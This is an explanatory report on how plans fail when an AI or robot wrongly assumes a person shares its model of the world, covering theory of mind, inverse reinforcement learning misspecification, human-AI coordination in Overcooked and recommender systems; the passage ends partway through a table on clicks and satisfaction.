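# When a plan wrongly assumes that another party shares its model of the world: how such plans fail, and how the mismatch is detected and corrected

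## What does a plan assume about another party's beliefs?

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. An agent (a robot, a program or a person) that helps or works with another party has to consider that party's model of the world as well as its own when it plans. Often it assumes the two models are the same. If they differ, the plan can fail even when it is correct according to the agent's own model.

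Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, illustrates the problem with a person who has come to a kitchen to switch on either of two ovens. One oven is on the near side of a wall, and the other is on the far side, through a one-way door. Oil has just spilled in front of the far oven, but the person last saw the room before the spill and doesn't know about it. A software assistant has detected the oil through sensors, but it can only pass on information. The person starts walking towards the door. If the assistant waits until they have gone through, a warning will keep them off the oil but leave them trapped on the far side with no oven they can safely reach, so the timing of the warning needs its own calculation.

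### The parts of a planning model

Planning researchers have an exact way of writing down what the person and the assistant disagree about. A planning model has five parts, M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a list of facts that can be true or false, such as "the oven is on" or "there is oil on this square". A is the set of available actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. I is the initial state, meaning the facts that hold at the start. G is the goal, and C gives each action a cost. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, performing it produces the state

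δ(s, a) = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

or in words, the old state plus the facts the action adds, minus the facts it deletes. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal. It is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

A plan is therefore valid or invalid only relative to a model. Walking to the far oven is a valid plan in the person's model but not in the assistant's. Four models matter in a case like this.

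| Symbol | Model | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| M_A | the agent's own model of the task | includes the oil |
| M_B | the other party's actual model | a clean floor |
| M̂_B | the agent's estimate of M_B | whatever the assistant supposes the person knows |
| M_E | what the other party believes the agent's model to be | what the person supposes the assistant knows |

The last of these is easy to overlook. Someone who believes the assistant watches the floor may take its silence as an all-clear, but someone who thinks it only runs the oven timers won't.

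### Two gaps

None of the four models is the world itself, so two separate kinds of error are possible. The other party has a false belief when their model differs from the world, as when a person thinks a dirty floor is clean. The agent makes a modelling error when what it assumes the other party believes (M̂_B) differs from what they do believe (M_B).

A person can have a false belief without the assistant making a modelling error, and the reverse is also possible. If the person has not heard about the oil and the assistant correctly supposes this, only the person is mistaken. If the person noticed the oil from the doorway but the assistant still thinks they do not know about it, the assistant has made a modelling error and will interrupt unnecessarily. The dangerous case is when the person does not know about the oil but the assistant thinks they do. The assistant then expects them to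 turn towards the near oven, so saying nothing is the right plan given its assumptions.

Recent work on language-model agents mostly addresses the first gap. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "belief-reality mismatch" as a setting in which at least one of the user's task-relevant assumptions is inconsistent with the actual state. In its example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that a software package is absent and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate installation with its own set of packages. An assistant that follows the request literally repeats the installation and leaves the error in place. To fix the error, it has to work out which belief led to the request.

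Another party's false belief need not do much damage if the agent knows about it. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) shows this with a robot and a person cooking pasta. The robot salts the water and turns on the stove, and the person fetches the pasta and pours it in once both are done. If the person is out of the room while the robot works, they will see when they return that the stove is on, but they cannot see whether the water is salted. An older planner assumed that everyone immediately learns of every action, so it made plans in which, for instance, the person waits for the robot to add salt that is already in the pot. The new planner keeps a separate record of what the person could have seen, and has the robot tell them it has added the salt.

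They compared the two planners on this task and on a box-packing task, with 512 starting situations in each. In 448 of these, the robot and the person began with different beliefs. The older planner produced a workable plan in 21.8 per cent of cases on average. It always succeeded when the beliefs agreed at the start, so it must have succeeded in only about one in ten of the other cases. The new planner succeeded every time, and about 62 per cent of its plans had the robot tell the person something. The other plans needed no remark, often because the person could find out what mattered by looking around.

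The planner achieved a perfect score in tests where the robot always knew the true state of the world and had a correct record of the person's beliefs. That record was correct by construction, since no real person took part. The tests therefore show that false beliefs are manageable when there is no modelling error. They don't show how the planner would perform with a person whose beliefs differed from the record, for example because they had tasted the water.

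### What the parties can disagree about

Mismatches can also be sorted by the part of the planning model they affect. In the oil example, the person and the assistant disagree about the present state. If the person thinks the door opens from both sides, they are mistaken about an action's effects or preconditions. If they expect the assistant to mop up the oil, they are wrong about which actions are available. If the assistant believes any oven will do but the person wants the larger one, the two differ over the goal, and the assistant may direct the person to an oven they have no use for.

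Caglar makes the sorting precise by turning each model into a set of short statements of the form "the initial state has fact f", "the goal has fact f" or "action a has precondition f". The difference between two models is then the number of statements that appear in only one of the sets. This encoding requires both parties to use the same list of facts and the same names for actions. A person who has never heard of Python environments arguably doesn't meet that requirement, because they lack the fact itself and not just its truth value. The encoding also leaves out costs, which people can disagree about.

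### Predicting people from their beliefs

To build M̂_B, an agent needs what psychologists call a theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The standard test for it uses a false belief. In the version in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story.

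Every child in the study got the control questions right. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. Those 16 all pointed to where the marble really was, so in the notation above, they used M_A to answer a question about M_B.

Younger children make the same mistake. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, across countries and many variants of the task. A child who was merely confused would guess, so scoring below chance suggests a consistent error. The test has to give Sally a false belief because, if her belief were true, a child who ignored it and reported the marble's location would still answer correctly.

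*UserHarness* (2026), a method for language-model agents, applies this test to stories in which people come and go while objects move between containers. It records the true state of the environment separately from what each user has observed, and derives each user's belief from those observations. It then uses the state to answer questions about reality, and a user's goal and belief together to answer questions about where that user will search. The method solves these stories exactly, but they are an easy case because the text states who was present for each event, information the kitchen assistant isn't given.

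Beliefs and goals still do not fix behaviour completely, since people take detours and change their minds. A common way to allow for this is noisily rational choice, in which cheaper plans are more likely but no valid plan is ruled out:

P(π) = exp(−β·C(π)) / Σ exp(−β·C(π′))

Here π is a plan, C(π) is its cost, and the sum runs over all the plans the person could choose. The parameter β sets how strongly cost affects the choice. At β = 0 every valid plan is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the plan with the lowest cost. Caglar uses β = 1 and counts each step in the kitchen as one unit of cost, so a six-step route is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as an eight-step route.

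The predicted probability of a route depends on whose model is used to calculate its cost. In the person's model, the cost of the route across the oil is its number of steps. In the assistant's model, that route is invalid, which the formula treats as infinite cost, and exp(−∞) is zero. An assistant that predicted the person's behavior from a copy of its own model would therefore give zero probability to the route the person is about to take.

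### Knowing what the other knows

A plan may need both parties to know a fact and each to know that the other knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may think she is the only one who knows. Once someone says it aloud, each student knows that the others know, knows that they know she knows, and so on without end. Philosophers call this common knowledge.

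Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these conditions in levels: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when every level holds. A well-known puzzle shows why the levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second. Before the announcement, Alice had to allow that her forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and wouldn't know that anyone was muddy. After the announcement, Bob would have said yes immediately if he had seen no mud, so Alice can infer from his "no" that her forehead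 is muddy. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because neither would have known that the other had been told.

In a milder version of this in the kitchen, the person spots the oil without remarking on it. Both parties then know about the oil, but the assistant does not know that the person knows, so it will still plan a warning. Halpern and Moses prove that full common knowledge is unattainable where messages may fail to arrive. Practical systems tend to model only a level or two of nested beliefs, which is about as far as M_E goes.

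### From plan recognition to human-aware planning

Much of this goes back to question-answering programs. A helpful answer depends on the plan behind the question, so researchers in the early 1980s built systems to infer that plan. A typical rule was that if someone wants a condition to hold, and that condition is a precondition of some action, they probably want to perform the action. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, asked whether the person asking or the system is supposed to believe that the condition is a precondition. In practice, the systems had a single set of rules about actions and treated it as belonging to both.

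Pollack argued that an observer must keep the actor's beliefs separate from its own, because assuming that they match fails whenever the actor has a bad plan. On her account, a plan is a state of mind. Someone who intends to call the hospital to ask how Kathy is feeling has a plan even if Kathy went home yesterday, because they believe it will work.

Her main example is a user who wants to stop Tom from reading a file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. The observer may judge the plan unexecutable if no such setting exists, or ill-formed if the setting exists but will not keep Tom out. It may also find the question incoherent if it can't think of any belief that would explain why the user is asking, as with someone who wants to learn to stand on their head in order to talk to Kathy.

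Suppose the plan fails because Tom is the system manager and file permissions do not bind system managers. The user might not know Tom's job, or might not know the rule. The first is a mistake about the present state and the second is about what an action does, and they call for different replies. Pollack's program generated candidates for the user's beliefs by taking the observer's beliefs about an action and either attributing them to the user unchanged or dropping one of the conditions. The program was a small demonstration that handled a few key examples. It assumed that the observer's beliefs were complete and correct, which Pollack thought reasonable for a question-answering system but untenable for conversation in general. *Ascribing Plans to Agents* (Konolige and Pollack, 1989) extended the approach into a more general theory of plan recognition, which also did not assume that the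 observer considers the actor's plan correct.

Human-aware planning, a branch of robotics and AI planning, adopted the distinction and added the other party's expectations of the planner. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) uses the running example of a robot that searches a collapsed building on behalf of a commander whose map predates the disaster. The robot plans with its own model, its estimate of the commander's model, and its estimate of what the commander expects it to do. It can then behave as expected, even if that is less efficient, or take the better route and explain why, which is the idea behind model reconciliation. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends this to cases where a person is uncertain about what the robot did unseen. In one example, the robot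 may put a cube into one of two opaque boxes while the person is away at another table. The person comes back knowing that it could have used either box. The robot can tell them which one it used, wait for them to ask, or delay placing the next cube until they are there to watch.

All of these planners depend on a roughly accurate model of the person. Chakraborti and colleagues call a commander's mistaken view of the robot a "known unknown", because the robot knows its own model and can correct the view. They call the robot's mistaken view of the commander an "unknown unknown", and the only sign of it may be an explanation that doesn't satisfy the commander. Researchers have been slow to address this second case. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, reviewed systems that use a model of a person to decide what to tell them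 about a task, and found that all of them implicitly assumed the model was identical to the person's actual beliefs.

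## How does a wrong model of the other party make a plan fail?

Suppose a household robot is helping a person in a kitchen with two cupboards. The left one has always held the plates, and it also held the cups until this morning, when someone moved them to the right one. The robot saw this, but the person didn't. If the robot plans as though the person knows what it knows, so that M̂_B is a copy of M_A, the plan can fail in four ways.

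The robot can misread the person's goal if it wrongly assumes that they share its model of the world. For example, the person walks to the left cupboard for a cup, but the robot's model correctly lists only plates there. The robot infers that the person wants plates and starts laying the table.

The robot can also carry out a mistaken request. The person has wet hands and asks the robot to open the left cupboard. It does so, and the person still has no cup. This can happen even if the robot knows they want a cup, because it may assume they have a good reason for wanting that cupboard opened. The programmer in the previous section who wanted a package reinstalled made the same kind of request.

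A joint plan can depend on something the partner doesn't know. If a robot boils the water and leaves the cups to a person who lacks the knowledge the plan assumes, the tea will be late. The partner may be missing a convention rather than a fact, such as who gives way when two people meet in a narrow gap.

Finally, the partner can obstruct a sound plan. The robot heads for the right cupboard, but the person thinks it holds only pans and calls the robot back.

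### Misreading the goal

The first of these failures is easy to put into numbers. Say the robot begins with no idea whether the person wants a cup or a plate, so each has a probability of 0.5. People go to the cupboard where they believe the thing is 90 per cent of the time and to the other one 10 per cent of the time. If the robot assumes the person knows about the move, someone who wants a plate goes left with probability 0.9 and someone who wants a cup goes left with probability 0.1. When the person goes left, Bayes' rule gives

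P(plate | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now let the robot allow an even chance that the person has not heard about the move. Someone who wants a plate still goes left with probability 0.9, since the plates never moved. Someone who wants a cup goes left with probability 0.1 if they have heard and 0.9 if they haven't, which averages to 0.5. The same walk to the same cupboard now gives

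P(plate | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

If the robot were certain that the person had not heard, it would put the probability that a plate is the right thing to bring at 0.5, and the walk would be no evidence. The difference between 0.90 and 0.64 is large enough to change what the robot does. Suppose the penalty is 1 for bringing the wrong thing and 0.2 for asking. At 0.90, the robot expects a penalty of only 0.10 if it guesses, so it brings a plate. At 0.64, it expects a penalty of 0.36 if it guesses, so it asks.

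### Which errors can reward inference tolerate?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general form of this problem. An algorithm infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a person might take, from that person's actions. To do this, it needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy (the probability of each action in each situation). Of the three common models, the first assumes that people act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, applies the previous section's noisily rational choice to one action at a time. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people balance reward against keeping their actions as random as possible, with a weight that sets the balance. Real people follow none of these models exactly, so the algorithm is always misspecified to some degree.

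*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which errors each rule can tolerate. The optimality rule tolerates none. With the Boltzmann rule, however, the algorithm will infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. If the algorithm must also rank all the other policies correctly, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value of β. Similarly, with the maximal causal entropy rule, the algorithm ranks all policies correctly when only the rule's weight is wrong.

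None of the three is robust to a wrong assumption about the dynamics the person plans with, meaning what they think each action leads to. This is the important case for this report, because a person who wrongly thinks that opening the left cupboard will produce a cup is planning with mistaken dynamics. A wrong assumption about the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, is just as bad.

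The 2023 theorems required a perfect match between the inferred and the true optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly correct assumptions about the dynamics do not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, as they had supposed in 2023 that they would. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. However close the assumed dynamics are to the person's, the distance between the inferred and the true reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

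An assistant that is wrong about what people believe can infer the wrong preferences from their behaviour. Suppose a drawer opens on half of all tugs, but two people believe it opens on 60 per cent of them, and the assistant assumes they know the true figure. The two have the same preferences, except that one also gains 40 points whenever the drawer opens and loses 60 whenever it sticks. That person thinks these extra stakes are worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 per tug, so the two behave identically. The stakes are actually worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 per tug, so a good assistant would keep that person away from the drawer and leave the other alone. But because the assistant sees the same behaviour from both, it infers the same preferences, and it must be wrong about at least one of them.

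A smaller error doesn't remove the problem. If the person believes the drawer opens on 51 per cent of tugs, then with stakes of +490 and −510 they again expect to break even but actually lose an average of 10 points per tug. But the smaller the error, the larger the stakes have to be compared with everything else the person cares about.

The argument about discounting is similar. Someone can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. If the reward for reaching the stop rises by γ₁x and the reward for the onward leg falls by x, the two changes cancel for a person with discount factor γ₁. For a person with discount factor γ₂, they leave a difference of (γ₁ − γ₂)x, which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing x.

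A small error about how a person behaves can also lead to a large error about what they want. Someone who very slightly prefers cups acts almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers plates, so slightly misreading their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate proved that every behavioural model in which similar rewards lead to similar behaviour has this weakness, even when people who are nearly indifferent to everything are excluded.

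These theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions can break the guarantee even if inference works well for nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate point out that ruling out such pairs in advance might restore a guarantee, provided the true reward is not ruled out with them.

### When do better models give better inferences?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) had already reached a more hopeful view, although it begins with a negative result. It considers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any recorded behaviour and any assumed model, it shows that there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the maximum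 possible. However, the proof depends on a very strange person who departs from the model at precisely the recorded actions.

To exclude such people, they assumed that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more attractive again. Under that condition,

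expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour in the situations the person actually gets into, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. So halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

They also showed that when a person has false beliefs about the dynamics, D is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times Δ_P, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ the discount factor and Δ_P the largest gap between what the person thinks an action will do and what the assistant takes them to think. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000, so the bound is weak unless Δ_P is tiny.

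The experiments are better evidence. In one set, a simulated person crossed a grid where 30 per cent of moves went astray, but underestimated how often this happened. Such a person heads for a distant goal when a smaller, nearer reward would be the better choice. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate will presumably conclude that they value the goal more than they do. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the size of the false belief.

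Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model that assumed near-perfect play and gradually shifted it towards the players' real behaviour. As they did, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but a designer who doesn't know how people really behave may not improve a model so directly.

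Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes only one reward function best fits the data, which is rarely so. They also object that it measures error by the numerical distance between rewards, although two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledged both limits. The two groups mostly disagree about how often the bad cases arise, which a theorem about what is possible can't settle. Skalse and Abate's later synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models led to large reward errors and more accurate ones reduced them. It seems fair to expect a better model of the person to help, but unwise to treat a nearly correct model as safe. A designer who carefully tunes β but takes the person's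 beliefs for granted is working on the one parameter whose errors don't harm the ranking of policies.

### Options the person never considered

A person's behaviour also depends on what they think they can choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper in front of two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and brightly wrapped, and the other is cheap and dull but contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the bright one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

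Under noisily rational choice, the probability that a person picks an option depends on which other options they consider. If the shopper considers only one pack, they pick it with probability 1 whatever their tastes, so the purchase is no evidence of what they like. The robot draws conclusions about their tastes only because it assumes they also considered the second pack. A false belief can have the same effect, since a person who is wrong about where the cup is never considers the right cupboard.

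Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the set of options the robot assumed overlapped with the real set. They simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds with patches of lava, using 24 cases of each kind of error. They measured regret, which is how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it inferred from the wrong set instead of what it would have inferred from the real one.

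| Best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | partly overlaps | −0.001 |
| No | too large | 0.228 |
| No | partly overlaps | 2.059 |

The first two rows show opposite regrets because swapping the robot's set with the person's exactly reverses the regret when the person would make the same choice from either set. If both arrangements are equally likely, the regret averages zero, though individual errors can still do harm.

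In the last row, the robot may leave out the person's worse options and include better ones that they never had. The option they chose can then be the worst in the robot's set. Because the robot assumes the person could have picked any of the others, it infers the opposite of what they want. In one simulation, the person had only poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared it with shorter, safer routes and concluded that they wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

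Most of that 2.059 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, and the highest was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure which options a person considered should assume there were many, because a set that is too large rarely leaves out the real ones. The peanut example shows that assuming too many options can also do harm, but the table suggests that it usually does less harm than assuming too few. However, the choice sets were random, and real people overlook options in more systematic ways. In a separate test, the researchers simulated people who only considered routes that ended at the goal, as one might on hearing the word "goal", and the regret was 0.666.

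### Helping someone who is still learning

In the cases so far, the person already knew what they wanted. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like. The person faces four slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, the person names a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the person sees whether it pays. The robot never sees the payouts and has to learn about them from what the person asks for next.

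In one experiment, a robot learned to help each of several simulated people and was then paired with people it had not trained for. The figures below are the change in reward compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the person really chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes "best so far" | Robot assumes the person already knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best machine so far, with 10 per cent random picks | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
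| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each machine as often as it is likely to be best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours machines that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to the best possible play) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Some wrong models still help. A robot that expected people to choose the best machine so far helped all four of the weaker learners. The Thompson sampling player did very slightly better with a robot built for the stay-or-switch player than with the robot built for Thompson sampling (0.66 against 0.60). Other wrong models were worse than no help. The player who picks the best machine so far gained only from a robot with the correct model, and did worse with any other robot than alone. The near-perfect player did worse with every robot than alone, even the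 one with the correct model, because the training only approximates the best assistance.

Most of the damage came from assuming that the person already knew the odds, and Chan and colleagues prove that this error can become permanent. Suppose someone tries a good machine, has bad luck and stops asking for it. A robot that assumes the person knows the odds also stops playing it. Neither of them then collects the evidence that would correct the person's false belief, so the robot's modelling error persists too. By contrast, in a version of the game where the robot could either play or let the person play, robots that allowed for learning first tried the machines on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and only then settled on a favourite.

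The stay-or-switch player gained the most from a correct model because each of its requests reveals whether the last round gave a reward. With a robot that could infer this, the player's rather poor strategy did nearly as well as the best unassisted play. A robot that misreads the requests benefits much less from them. All the players were simple programs, so the experiments show that the choice of model can determine whether assistance helps or harms, but not which model fits people.

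### Partners who don't know the convention

When two parties act together, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. This is fairly safe in a competitive game, because the agent does better if its opponent plays worse than expected. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a small game in which both players receive the same payoff to illustrate why cooperation is different. The agent expects its partner to make the best choice and heads for a shared reward of 8, but the partner chooses otherwise and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

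They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, as many times as they can before time runs out. Across five kitchens, 60 people were paired with one of three kinds of agent. One kind had learned by self-play, another had trained with a changing population of agents, and the third had trained with a simple imitation of human players, built from half of the roughly 16 games recorded in each kitchen. The third kind scored significantly higher overall. It clearly outscored the others in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two, where the imitation was poor.

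In effect, a self-play agent uses itself as its model of the partner. Carroll and colleagues tested how well each agent's own behaviour predicted what people did. The self-play agents' behaviour predicted it poorly, and their mistakes reflected this. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

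Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks and revised it after every move. Its score fell sharply with a simulated human partner, largely because it planned for perfect movement and the partner was much slower. Giving the planner the exact model that controlled the partner fixed this. But the planner got stuck in loops when it used a second human model, built in the same way from a different half of the recordings, so planning may need a more accurate model of the partner than learning does.

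Carroll and colleagues also considered that the agents trained with models imitating humans may have done better because they had met a wider range of situations, and that the models' resemblance to people hardly mattered. They thought this unlikely, but added that an agent trained by self-play on many kitchens might have to learn more general habits.

Researchers spent the next few years mostly widening the range of practice partners, but a pool can still be narrow in ways its designer doesn't notice. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners only made onion soup, the efficient choice. When paired with a person who wanted to make tomato soup, the agent misread the goal and spoiled the person's soups by adding to them. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead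 deliberately generated different conventions and trained an agent to cope with all of them. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner.

### What has changed since 2025

The alternative explanation from 2019 was partly right. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately and then paired them with one another. They repeated this with a second group of ten, which also practised starting from situations that arise when strangers play together, although each agent still trained only with itself. The extra practice helped, which it should not have done if clashing conventions were the whole problem.

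| Kitchen | Points lost with a stranger, ordinary self-play | Points lost after practice in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in *Overcooked* come largely from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination. Their conclusion is convincing for the Forced Coordination kitchen. But more than half of the loss remained in the ring-shaped kitchen, where the 2019 agents had fixed ideas about which way to walk. The usual score doesn't distinguish an agent that freezes because it lacks the skill to handle a plate on the wrong counter from one that walks into its partner because it has a wrong model of that partner.

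In kitchens newly designed for the game, players see only part of the room and some don't know the recipe, so one cook has to read the other's behaviour. Practice in unfamiliar situations was not enough in these kitchens, and every existing method performed poorly where partners had to agree on a signal during the game.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the other idea from 2019 by training self-play agents in many different kitchens. The agents cooperated well with new partners, including people, in kitchens they hadn't trained in. This undercut the common view that self-play can't produce good partners.

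Training in varied surroundings does not remove conventions altogether, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task where two agents must meet at one of two places. Agents trained in Jha's way coped with new locations but did much worse with new partners. When both the locations and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as Zhang's agent, which had trained with many partners in many settings and had also learned to predict what would happen next. In *Overcooked*, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens and scored highest with Zhang's. They also rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in either kitchen.

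This seems to be partly because the agent builds a rough model of its partner during play. The researchers could tell from its internal state whether the partner was a beginner or an expert. The agent put its onion in the nearest pot when playing with an expert, leaving the other pot to the partner. When the partner was a beginner, it finished the fuller pot itself so that at least one soup got made. It also predicted its partners' next movements better than chance, even when the partners were people, though Zhang and colleagues note that its internal state captures broad skill rather than a particular partner's finer intentions.

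The largest recent improvement came when Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write a program that plays the game. The models could test their programs only by pairing them with copies, as in self-play, but the instructions specified that the eventual partner would be written independently by someone else. In the harder kitchens of Gessler and colleagues, programs from separate runs cooperated far better than agents produced by any earlier method. Where partners had to agree on a signal during play, the best previous score with a stranger was 6 in the smaller kitchen and 23 in the larger one. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 and 218, close to their scores with their own copies.

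Some of the programs tried to model how a partner would respond, take on complementary roles and form conventions during the game. The training partner was still a copy, but the plan no longer assumed that the real partner would be one. The models probably had not memorised solutions, since GPT-6 Astra beat every earlier method in the six kitchens without being able to name any of them correctly. The ability to coordinate with strangers is recent and uneven. A study earlier in 2026 found that older models, which wrote their programs in a single attempt, coordinated poorly even in simple games. In one kitchen, Claude Opus 5 still fell from 209 points with its own copy to 120 with a stranger.

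Chirra and colleagues also gave models a written description of a convention for the card game Hanabi. Players in Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, and experienced players often agree beforehand on what a hint will mean. The resulting programs worked better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows the same convention. Using these programs to steer ordinary self-play training produced the best scores yet, both with that bot and with bots trained on records of human games. The researchers did not test the programs with live players, who might forget the convention or adapt to their partner partway through a game.

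## What goes wrong when a recommendation system misreads its users' beliefs?

A recommendation system, or recommender, is a program that chooses which videos, songs, products or posts to show each user of a service. Like the household robot that watches someone walk to a cupboard, it has to work out what people want from what they do. But its guesses also determine what people see next, so a wrong guess affects the behaviour it later learns from.

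### From clicks to preferences

A typical recommender records clicks, viewing time, likes and purchases, and learns to predict them for items a user hasn't seen yet. It then combines the predictions into a score, for instance

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · (expected viewing time)

and shows the items with the highest scores. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of behaviour counts. Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 used ten such predictions, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. They included whether a user would retweet a tweet and whether they would linger on it for at least two minutes.

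Every prediction in the formula can be accurate and the ranking can still be bad, since people don't always want what they click on. To treat behaviour as evidence of what someone wants, the recommender has to make some assumptions about that person, besides assuming that they noticed the alternatives, which the shopper with the peanuts did not:

- They know roughly what an item is like before they choose it, so their model of the item (M_B) matches the world.
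- They would also want the item on reflection, so their choice reveals their goal.
- They respond only to the item, and not to what they think the recommender will learn from the response. In other words, their picture of the recommender (M_E) doesn't affect what they do.

### Clicks based on a false belief

Suppose a recommender shows two items 1,000 times each. Item A has an exciting title and gets 600 clicks, but satisfies only 10 per cent of the people who click. Item B has a dull title and gets 300 clicks, but satisfies 80 per cent of the people who click.

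| | Shown | Clicks | Satisfied | Disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Item B | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 60 |

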